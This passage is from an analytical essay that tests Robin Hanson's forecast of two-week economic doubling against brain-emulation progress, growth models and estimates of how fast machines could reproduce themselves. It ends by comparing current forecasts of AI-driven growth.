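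A good explanation of why growth has been steady would be a better guide to whether it will stay steady than how long it has been so. Roodman finds accelerating growth easier to explain, because a larger economy produces more ideas and everyone can use them. The standard models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes it. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that steady growth ultimately comes from population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at much the same rate.

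Davidson favours the explanation that new ideas become harder to find, but a growing number of researchers has made up for it. If that is correct, the steady trend depends on growth in the research workforce, which cannot continue at its past rate once population growth slows. Growth per person would then decline unless something other than people could do the research.

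## Which technology could start a next mode

Past growth rates cannot show what would cause the next acceleration. Dividing industry's doubling time by an earlier speed-up gives the same estimate of the next doubling time whether the cause is fusion power, a new legal system or thinking machines, so each candidate needs its own argument. Hanson presents his argument in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, which begins by ruling out technologies that affect too little of the economy.

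### The sector-share test

In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of economic activity. Hanson argues that, because of diminishing returns, an improvement confined to one of these sectors could not greatly speed up overall growth.

Suppose a sector accounts for 10% of an economy's costs and an invention makes its output free. The workers and machines it used can move elsewhere, so the other 90% of the economy expands until it employs them all. Total output rises by about a ninth. If the change takes ten years, it adds roughly one percentage point to annual growth during that time and nothing afterwards. About half of the gain comes from the first halving of the sector's costs, and the rest comes from all later improvements.

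This calculation assumes that people keep using the cheaper product in the same proportion to everything else. If they buy so much more of it that it still takes 10% of their spending, the gains can continue, and the sector adds a tenth of its productivity growth to the economy's growth. But for the economy to double every month, the sector's productivity would have to double every three days.

Labour has a much larger share. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson counts much of the rest as indirect payment for labour, since company profits largely reflect earlier work by entrepreneurs. But a large share is not enough to start a new mode. If labour's two-thirds of costs became free in the same way, output would triple once, which is less than two doublings, whereas farming and foraging each lasted for at least seven doublings. The stronger reason for choosing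 labour is that it limits how fast everything else can grow. Factories can build more machines within months, but workers take about two decades to grow up and train. Machines that could do people's work would remove this limit, because they could also build more machine workers.

The test can mislead if applied too simply. In 1700 it would probably have excluded coal, iron and cotton spinning, which were small parts of a farming economy. A small sector can take over if its products replace what the rest of the economy makes, as crops replaced wild food. The test counts against inventions that only make the rest of the economy work better.

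### Energy, factories and computers

Advocates of cheap energy reply that every sector depends on it. Losing energy would indeed do far more damage than its share of costs suggests, but a surplus would do much less good. A bakery with half the power it needs may bake half as much bread, but giving it twice what it needs would not increase its output. Food, fodder and firewood made up much of the economy in farming societies, so a new source of energy could have passed Hanson's test then.

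Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, puts American energy use at about 10 kilowatts per person, a hundred times the muscle power of a labourer. Cheap energy might be necessary for a fast mode to last, because eight doublings of output would take about 250 times as much energy unless production became more energy-efficient.

Molecular manufacturing would use programmable machines to build products almost atom by atom. Hanson argues that even a radical version would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which makes up less than 10% of American output. J. Storrs Hall and other advocates reply that the technology matters because it could replicate itself. They argue that factories that could build more factories would also make buildings, vehicles and power stations cheap, so the share of the economy affected would be closer to the third of income that does not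 go to wages.

Whether that would be enough depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Suppose factories multiply without limit while the number of workers stays the same. In the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, where labour always earns the same share of income, output grows a third as fast as capital. Factories that doubled every month would then double output every three months, which would certainly be a new mode. But if the elasticity of substitution is one-half, unlimited capital would raise output by at most 50%. At that elasticity, a 10% fall in the price of capital relative to labour leads firms to use only about 5% more capital per worker. Hanson's dismissal of nanotechnology therefore holds if machines mainly complement workers, but not if they can easily replace them.

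A factory that can copy itself without workers needs something to replace their labour, so this candidate partly overlaps with AI. Such a factory may not need atomic-scale machinery. djbinder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote a series of posts on how fast an economy could grow with current production methods if AI and robots did the work. The robots could staff mines, steelworks and chip plants that together produced everything needed to build more of them.

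Computers and networks have grown much faster than the economy for decades without speeding it up. Hanson explains this by picturing an economy's tasks as a landscape, where higher ground represents tasks at which people have a greater advantage over machines. Machines do the tasks under water, and the water rises as they improve. The tasks still on land usually become more valuable. In the 1920s, for example, machines took over much of car assembly. Saddle makers and stable hands earned less as a result, but car designers and machinists earned more.

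On this view, cheaper computing has a limited effect as long as people still have to do many essential tasks. The effect would be much larger if machines reached a point where a small further improvement let them do a huge number of additional jobs at once. Computing could therefore be the early stage of a new mode, as the Foresight Institute's essay suggests, but only if it leads to machines that can do most of what people do.

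### New institutions

Many explanations of the Industrial Revolution treat laws, culture or high wages as the main cause and particular machines as a result. Changes of this kind affect every sector, so they easily pass Hanson's test. Hanson himself suggests that the process behind industry was a new way for scientists to share knowledge, which is closer to an institution than to a machine. Societies today could also do much more to encourage innovation. A company may earn more from a slightly better taxi app than from basic research, because the benefits of research take decades to arrive and go mostly to others.

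Nobody has described an institution that could produce anything like the growth in Hanson's forecast. Countries already have very different laws and customs. Good ones have helped some countries catch up quickly, but income per person in the most advanced economies has still grown by only about 2% a year. A reform that made this growth five times faster would be extraordinary, and income per person would still take about seven years to double. As long as people do the work, a doubling time of weeks is very hard to imagine, because people take years to grow up and train. Better institutions are a more plausible cause of a mild acceleration.

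### Copying a brain or training a machine

A brain emulation requires a scan that records the type and position of every part of every neuron, a model of how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer that can run the result. It does not require a theory of thought. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains that engineers need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why this works at higher levels of organisation.

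That was an important advantage in 2008, when researchers had no agreed route to human-level AI. Some expected it to come soon after computers matched the brain's processing power, and others hoped for a powerful new theory of intelligence. A third group had spent 23 years building Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered mostly by hand, which might eventually have contained enough facts for the system to start reading on its own. Hanson thought none of these approaches was likely to succeed soon.

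Robin Hanson thought brain emulation at least had known steps. He expected brain scans and computer hardware to become cheap enough within a few decades. Models of neurons might take longer, but researchers had already modelled some components with modest effort, and he saw no reason to think the rest would be harder. He therefore guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of achieving advanced machine intelligence within a century.

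The AI that has since succeeded also does not require understanding the mind. Engineers train large neural networks on text and other records of what people do, and the networks learn the kind of knowledge that Cyc's builders entered by hand. Hanson was right that engineers could copy human abilities without a theory of them, but human behaviour turned out to be much easier to record than synapses, the connections between neurons.

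### Brain emulation in 2026

The fully mapped brain with the most neurons belongs to a fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a wiring diagram, or connectome, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Even with AI's help, the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

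The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that checking it by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks it could now take about five years and $100 million. One reason is an AI tool that reduces human checking about 80-fold. Another is expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show its finest connections. Scaling up from the mouse still gives a cost of about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Binder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), estimates perhaps $4 billion with faster microscopes, but about 16,000 of them would have to run for a year.

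Hardware has developed much as Hanson expected, but data on the brain has not improved to match. His 2008 essay mentions a 2004 simulation of 8 million neurons. Twenty years later, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 10,000 times as many, all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, as Schons explains, and they gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has.

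A wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, and they still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. Critics often cite this as evidence against brain emulation. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists and swings its head as it crawls, so nobody has measured more than about half of its neurons at once. That explains the delay, but it also shows that an emulation needs a lot of activity data as well as a wiring diagram.

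Learning is harder to model. Most models keep the strength of each connection fixed. Binder expects an emulation built this way to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. To model learning, researchers would have to know how each type of neuron changes over hours and days. The methods that show single synapses destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot use them to follow the same synapse over time. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person under the long-term influence of a drug. This matters a great deal for Hanson's purposes, because an emulation that could not remember instructions for a few hours would be of little use as a worker.

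In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons, based on a real fly's wiring, exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. A few neurons control the fly's direction and speed, and separately trained software moves the legs. The company set the links between brain and body partly by hand, and the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

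Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that other neuroscientists concluded even a randomly connected network might do the same. Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering agrees that the virtual fly is not a full copy.

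Some projects with similar names do not attempt emulation. Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a "digital twin" could predict patterns of brain activity, but the scans do not show individual cells or the connections between them.

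Schons thinks a human emulation could be built by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars if work on smaller brains succeeds, but says it might take another 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains. That would be a serious problem for Hanson's scenario, in which an emulation is valuable because it already has the skills of an experienced worker. An emulation built from combined data might have to learn a job from the beginning.

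The first emulations would also be expensive to run. Binder estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which many AI data centres use, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, all the AI computing power he expects to exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000. At $25,000 per chip, the hardware for one emulation would cost $500 million. Hanson supposed that the millionth copy might cost thousands of dollars or less. To fall from $500 million to $5,000, the cost would have to halve nearly 17 times, which would take more than 30 years if it halved every two years. Specialised hardware might shorten that considerably.

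### AI not copied from brains

As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. Binder puts annual spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. He expects AI with general human-level abilities within 20 years and probably within five to ten. He thinks a human emulation would probably take at least another year even with help from superintelligent AI, because researchers would still have to grow neurons, prepare tissue and test the process on mice.

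According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Hanson still expected in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other cheap human-level AI, although most researchers disagreed. The same page gives a median date of 2064 for emulation from Anders Sandberg, another long-standing writer on the subject. In the blog post he wrote after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson was more open to the possibility of AI unlike a human mind.

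Brain emulation by 2064 would still fit Hanson's original guess of "within a century". But his ranking of emulation ahead of other AI now looks wrong, because other AI already does a wide range of paid work and emulation does none. That ranking could still prove right only if AI progress stalled for decades before AI could do the remaining human tasks, while neuroscience kept advancing.

AI has not yet passed the most important test, because world growth has not risen. In the landscape picture, growth need not rise much until machines can do nearly all the essential tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but it also makes AI hard to rule out on the basis of slow growth.

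Another check is to look for a process that is already growing at the new rate, as Hanson did for industry. Crawford cites an estimate that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that is the right process and it keeps its present rate, the economy would eventually double every ten months too. That is about 18 times as fast as doubling every 15 years, well short of Hanson's hundredfold speed-up. The comparison is rough, because investment from the rest of the economy now pays for most of the chips. Growth in computing power could slow when that money runs short, or speed up if machines took over making the chips.

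### What depends on emulations

Hanson's case for much faster growth does not require emulations. In IEEE Spectrum, he argues that it would be enough for cheap, computer-like machines to do most important mental tasks as well as people, and for robots to do much of the physical work that wages now pay for.

Copying skills does not require emulations either. Hanson imagines training a few emulations intensively and making many copies of the best ones. Crawford describes much the same advantage for AI workers, which are copies of one trained model. A company can test a change and, if it works, apply it to every copy. AI developers already do this when they release a new version of a model.

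How sudden the change is depends more on which technology comes first. Hanson expects that once an emulation became cheaper than a person in one job, it would soon be cheaper in most others, because it would have roughly human abilities across nearly all mental tasks. Other AI is much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it may take over jobs one group at a time. The tasks that still needed people would then limit growth for longer.

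Crawford also thinks AI is the best candidate for a fourth era, but expects it to take decades to transform most of the economy because people must first adapt it to each use. Farming spread by only about a kilometre a year, and horses still did most of the ploughing and hauling two centuries after the first steam engines. Crawford expects the new era eventually to bring double-digit annual growth, with output doubling in years rather than weeks. A gradual start would not rule out a much faster mode later, since growth could jump once machines took over the last tasks that held it back.

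Hanson's description of the society that would follow depends on emulations much more than his growth forecast does. Emulations would inherit the desires of the people whose brains were scanned, so he can use economics and psychology to predict how emulations would work, form groups and compete. Those predictions do not carry over to an AI with different motives, except for low wages for machine workers, which follow from cheap copying rather than from having a human mind.

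## Whether an economy of machine workers could double in weeks

How fast an economy of machine workers could grow depends on how quickly it could build workers and equipment, and on how quickly both would improve. This is partly an engineering question, and one can study it without assuming anything about past growth modes. An estimated doubling time near two weeks would be separate support for Hanson's historical forecast, but if the estimate were a year or more, machine labour alone would not explain so large a speed-up.

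In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gives three reasons to expect faster growth once machines can do most mental work. Factories can build a machine worker much sooner than parents and schools can raise a human one, which he thinks could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. Computing costs have long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so if most workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall at that faster rate. A growing computer sector would also have more users and developers, which should speed up its progress.

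### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, builds these ideas into a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*α* × *K*^*β* × *M*^*γ*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, from factories to education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson uses 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Without such diminishing returns, the model would have no steady growth rate once machines did all the work.

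Ordinary computers complement people in this formula, because more computers make each hour of labour more valuable. Machine workers are substitutes, because Hanson adds them to the number of human workers in *L*. Investors start building them once the wage for human work covers the yearly cost of owning a machine. That cost is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices fall. At 5% interest, with prices halving every two years, a $100,000 machine has to earn about $40,000 a year, mostly to make up for its falling value.

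The steady growth rate of output is then

*g* = (*a* + *α* × *n* + *γ* × *p*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*),

where *a* is the growth of technology, *n* is population growth and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets *a* at 1% and *n* at 1.5%, and halving every two years makes *p* about 35%. Growth comes to 4.3% a year, close to the late twentieth-century rate. When machines take over all the work, labour's exponent passes from people to computers, so *α* falls to zero and *γ* rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to about 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

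| Version of the model | Continuous growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines do all the work | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep a fifth of labour's share, in jobs only humans can do | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do all the work, and every exponent is 20% higher | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Machines do all the work, but computer prices stay constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

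The last row, a new calculation from Hanson's parameters, shows that falling computer prices produce nearly all of the acceleration. At constant prices, the ability to build workers at will raises growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%, because diminishing returns offset most of the benefit. Copying workers would matter much more if returns diminished less. In the fourth row, the exponents add up to 0.92 instead of 0.77, which alone cuts the doubling time by two-thirds.

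Eighteen months is about 40 times as long as two weeks, but the two arguments did not differ this much when Hanson wrote the paper. The paper cites his 1998 work on growth modes for a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. The doubling time forecast from historical growth fell to weeks only later.

A more detailed version ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than machines, and has machines take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest first. Suppose people's advantage is three times larger at the 75th percentile of jobs than at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in about four years. Gradual automation can therefore produce a rapid change in growth.

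### When progress depends on experience

In the basic model, technology improves at a fixed pace however large the economy becomes. Hanson also tries a version in which people get better at making things as they make more of them. Each doubling of all the computers ever built cuts their cost by almost half, and technology in general improves with total past output. The growth rate becomes

*g* = *α* × *n* / (1 − *β* − *φ* − *γ*/(1 − *ψ*)),

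where *φ* measures how strongly general technology improves with experience and *ψ* does the same for computers. To match a 16-year doubling time, *φ* has to be about 0.23 and *ψ* about 0.89. The bottom of the fraction is then only 0.087.

Because *ψ* is close to one, dividing by 1 − *ψ* multiplies any change in the computer exponent about ninefold. If machines take over just 0.009 of labour's exponent of 0.25, the denominator shrinks to about 0.006 and the doubling time drops to 13 months. If they take over 0.01, the denominator becomes negative, and steady growth is no longer possible because output would accelerate without limit. In the basic model, a change of 0.009 only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14.

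The formula is too sensitive to serve as a forecast, because it moves from ordinary growth to no steady rate when machines take over just 4% of labour's share. It does show that growth need not stop speeding up at a doubling time of 18 months. If computers improve with use, growth could keep speeding up until something outside the equations limits it. The most obvious limit is construction time, which the model leaves out. Hanson assumes that factories can build any amount of capital instantly and that none of it wears out.

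### How fast machines can reproduce themselves

An economy cannot keep doubling faster than its machines, power plants and factories can build copies of themselves. Damon Binder, who posts as djbinder, estimates this limit in the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One of his examples is a $30,000 robot that replaces human labour worth $30 an hour. It works nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, so it produces about $260,000 of value annually and pays for itself in six weeks. If its owner continuously spent the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double about every four weeks.

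That pace could last only while there were idle workplaces for the new robots. A welding robot earns $30 an hour because the workshop, the steel supply and the power plant already exist. Once robots had filled those workplaces, the economy would also have to build more of everything else, most of which takes far longer than a robot to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, note that American manufacturing produced value equal to about 48% of its physical capital in 2022, so the capital takes about two years to produce its own value.

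Davidson and Hadshar shorten the two years to roughly one, mainly because automated factories could run day and night and AI could manage them better. Their other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They then adjust for the cost of new factories. A robot's present price includes only a small part of that cost, because a factory's owner can spread it over perhaps ten years. If the economy doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves about ten times faster. With this and other corrections, the second estimate also comes to about a year, though they have less confidence in it. The note's appendix gives a more cautious figure for initial doubling times, "a few years".

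Binder's method also covers the rest of the supply chain. American input-output tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and companion data show how much equipment each one uses and how fast it wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses these data to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. In an economy growing this fast, construction would make up about 20% of output instead of today's 5%, and machinery 17% instead of 1%.

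| Included in the estimate | Equipment used as today | Round-the-clock shifts, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing added | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy added | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays added | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
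| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 3 years | 26 months | 15 months |

The first row matters most for Hanson's forecast. Even if labour cost nothing, an economy using today's methods would take six months or more to double, because equipment would still need time to produce more equipment. The price of robots therefore makes little difference. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts rises from 11 months to 18, before the later adjustments.

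These estimates assume that AI and robots can already do all the work. They also assume that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain, and plausible estimates of the brain's computing span a factor of 10,000. In replies to readers, djbinder accepts that AI needing a thousand times more computing could slow growth considerably, but does not expect this to last long. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries at projected 2030 costs would also slow growth, raising the doubling time from 11 months to about 18 before counting construction delays.

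Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He counts physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity, and does not convert it into market value because prices would change too much. World product could grow more slowly if people spent most of their income on things machines could not make.

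### Getting started from today's economy

The present economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to begin growing at the maximum rate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to reach that rate while keeping consumption at its present level. It uses energy production to track the size of the economy, since every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. With round-the-clock operation and no construction delays, energy production doubles after 2.4 years, again 1.4 years later, and a third time just over a year after that. Realistic delays lengthen the first doubling to about four years.

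In a simpler calculation in the same part, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into a self-reproducing robot sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The delay is small relative to the cut in investment because the robot sector grows exponentially, as a new growth mode does in Hanson's account. Starting much smaller means the sector needs only a few more doublings to dominate the economy.

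Better use of human workers could raise output before there were many robots. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI advises them in real time. They guess that better workers, better-run companies and office staff moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. This one-time gain would be a little over three doublings. If it took ten years, it would add growth of about 26% a year, far slower than doubling in weeks.

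### Better production methods and the problem of delay

Today's factories suit an economy in which labour is expensive and equipment has decades to pay for itself. If output doubled every year, a machine that lasted 30 years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. Cheaper machines that wore out sooner would be a better investment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much changes like this could speed up growth without new inventions. The estimate leaves out offices and other things that exist only for human staff, assumes that average plants move closer to the productivity of the best ones, and allows older methods that used more labour and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 might need ten times as many workers as a modern one, but this would hardly matter if robots were cheap.

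Together these changes cut the doubling time to four to eight months, if the economy reinvests all its output. Reinvesting half would roughly double those times. Binder does not think existing or historical methods could produce much faster growth, and leaves new technology to a later part of the series.

Construction delays are the main reason it is hard to get from months to weeks. Suppose that each dollar of working capital produces *r* dollars of new capital a year, and that new capital takes *d* years to start working. If the economy doubles every *T* years, its growth rate is

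0.693/*T* = *r* × 2^(−*d*/*T*).

The last term is there because equipment entering use today comes from the smaller economy that existed *d* years ago. A delay of one doubling time halves the growth rate that a given *r* can support, and a delay of six doubling times cuts it 64-fold. Builders commit materials gradually, so a factory that takes six months to build has an average delay of about three months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is about the fastest that anyone now builds a large plant. The table, calculated from this formula, shows how productive capital would have to be:

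| Doubling time | Yearly output needed per dollar of capital, no delay | Same, with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.69 | $0.82 |
| 3 months | $2.77 | $5.50 |
| 1 month | $8.30 | $67 |
| 2 weeks | $18 | about $1,600 |

Binder's highest figure for current methods, with free labour and machines that never stop, is $1.38. Doubling every two weeks would require capital 13 times as productive as that even if new factories started working instantly, and over a thousand times as productive if they took six months to build. Machine workers alone could not achieve this. The economy would also need equipment that cost much less relative to its output and that other machines could get running within days.

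Much smaller machines might make this possible. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had separately estimated that a machine shop could reproduce itself in about a year. He found that this would fall to about five weeks if everything were five times smaller, ran continuously and used shorter-lived equipment. Many processes speed up as parts shrink, because tools have less distance to travel and less material to move. A miniature economy could multiply quickly and then build full-sized goods. The commenter calls his analysis crude, and found exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. But his result is one of the few within a factor of three of Hanson's two weeks.

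### Whether growth would keep accelerating

A doubling time of months could still shorten to weeks if the economy improved its technology as it grew. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a condition for this. Suppose that a 1% increase in machines and AI workers directly raises output by *β* per cent, and that a 1% increase in research effort raises productivity by *k* per cent in the long run. If *β* + *k* is greater than one, a 1% increase in these inputs eventually raises output by more than 1%. Reinvesting that output then increases inputs by a larger percentage than before, so growth accelerates.

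They take *k* to be about 0.32 for the American economy, so growth accelerates if *β* is above 0.68. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, which is above that threshold. His 45% growth rate is therefore steady only because his basic model does not let a larger economy do more research.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that research productivity is falling sharply. The value of 0.32 already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so the decline alone does not refute the argument, though it would if ideas became much harder to find than they have been. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that something other than a shortage of researchers may be holding back growth today, in which case automating research would help less.

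In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5% of research elsewhere makes output infinite within six years.

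The simulation cannot show how fast an economy could grow, because its output becomes infinite, which is impossible in a real economy. A curve that reaches infinity passes through every doubling time, including two weeks and two seconds. This kind of growth theory can predict whether growth would accelerate, but the maximum speed depends on how machines are built, which the equations leave out.

Another model, by Erdil and Besiroglu, assumes no technological progress and depends only on the cost of an AI worker. They estimate this at about $15,000. At that cost, saving 20% of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year. Their formula implies that doubling in two weeks would require AI workers that cost about $430 each, even if the economy saved everything and nothing wore out. If hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, as in the estimate they cite, reaching that cost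 would take about 13 years.

This looks much more achievable than it does on Binder's figures because the two models treat equipment differently. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, enough cheap workers can always make up for a shortage of factories. In Binder's basic calculation, each industry needs a fixed amount of equipment, so even free workers cannot bring the doubling time below six months. The truth is probably in between, but Binder's assumption seems closer to it for growth this fast, since a thousand extra workers cannot make one furnace melt a thousand times as much steel.

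Davidson and Hadshar estimate how learning could speed up the growth in the number of machines. In most industries they looked at, costs halve after production doubles between one and ten times, and for the economy as a whole it takes about three doublings. If robots became half as expensive to make, their number could grow twice as fast. An economy that at first doubled in a year, and whose doubling time halved after every three doublings, would be doubling every two weeks in less than six years. By then it would have doubled about 14 times and become some 16,000 times larger.

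That is more growth than either foraging or farming produced over its whole span in Hanson's fits, and it may need more energy than is available on Earth. According to the same note, world energy use could rise between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, or 10 to 13 doublings. The number of robots could multiply much further, because the world has made fewer than 100,000 humanoid ones so far. But factories, mines and power plants do not start from such a small number, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower learning in any of them could hold back the rest. Two-week doubling would then require faster learning than in the economy as a whole, or production that used much less energy.

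Living things show that rapid self-reproduction is physically possible. Under good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. On this basis, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. But flies eat food that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to produce steel or computer chips. So they are better evidence that small, self-building machines could double in weeks than that a whole industrial economy could.

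### Slow tasks, experiments and rules

Tasks that machines cannot speed up would limit growth even if everything else became very fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they restrain a growth explosion. In their preliminary estimates, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Moving tasks from people to machines therefore speeds growth, but output still depends on the tasks that are not automated.

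Binder replies that people could move into the remaining tasks. If only one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer if the economy doubles every year, because 20-fold growth would take more than four years, which engineers could use to automate the rest. If it doubles every two weeks, engineers would have about nine weeks to do this.

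Even incomplete automation could produce a large one-time gain. In one example from Erdil and Besiroglu, AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and output rises 100-fold although people still do the rest. Spread over ten years, that increase would mean output doubling every 18 months. To match Hanson's forecast, the same increase would have to happen in about three months. The example also assumes practically unlimited AI labour, whereas they estimate that all the computing hardware that existed when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

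New technology needs physical experiments, and Davidson and Hadshar expect some kinds of progress to wait until robots have built more laboratories and test equipment. More laboratories would allow more tests at once but would not shorten a test that takes a fixed time. For example, it takes six months to check whether a new material lasts six months, and an economy that doubled every two weeks would double 13 times before the result came in. It would have to rely on simulations or use designs before anyone knew how long they lasted.

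Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that land, energy and other inputs are hard to expand quickly, but find that few people who raise it calculate how much growth these shortages would allow. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year, because countries that allowed AI would gain so much wealth and military power. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

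That argument applies better to growth of 30% a year than to doubling every two weeks. Rules can slow very fast growth without banning anything, because waiting three months for a permit has the same effect as three more months of construction. Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that approvals take no time.

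## What current forecasts of AI-driven growth say

The engineering estimates describe an economy in which machines do all the work. Most forecasters look instead at the next five to fifteen years, when people would still do much of it. Their forecasts range from almost no change in the current growth rate to an economy that doubles every year.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider annual growth of 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They quote several people in the AI industry who expect much more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" suggests 30% or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings"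 in the 2030s.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the American economy up to 2030 for Anthropic's research institute. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The table converts all these growth rates, and those from two simulations by Jones and Tonetti, into doubling times and compares them with the two-week doubling time that Hanson's historical method gives.

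| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple of two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, no AI | 2.0% | 35 years | 900 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 2.4% | 29 years | 750 |
| Jones and Tonetti, automation at its past pace, 2075 (per person) | 2.5% | 28 years | 730 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years | 370–460 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2030 | 5.4% | 13 years | 330 |
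| Jones and Tonetti, automation at the computer industry's pace, 2040 (per person) | nearly 10% | 7 years | 190 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years | 130–190 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2030 | 15.4% | 4.5 years | 120 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 years | 70 |
| Douglas, if the economy doubles yearly | 100% | 1 year | 26 |
| Hanson | at least 6 million-fold | 1.3–2.3 weeks | about 1 |

Douglas gave no growth rate. Moll and Imas take the remark to mean 100% a year, but three doublings in ten years would need only 23% a year. The doubling times also assume that growth stays at the stated rate, and the extreme scenario does not show that it would. The scenario's 15.4% growth is for a single year in which AI is spreading quickly, and its output in 2030 is only about 50% higher than in 2024.

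### Why capable AI may raise output slowly

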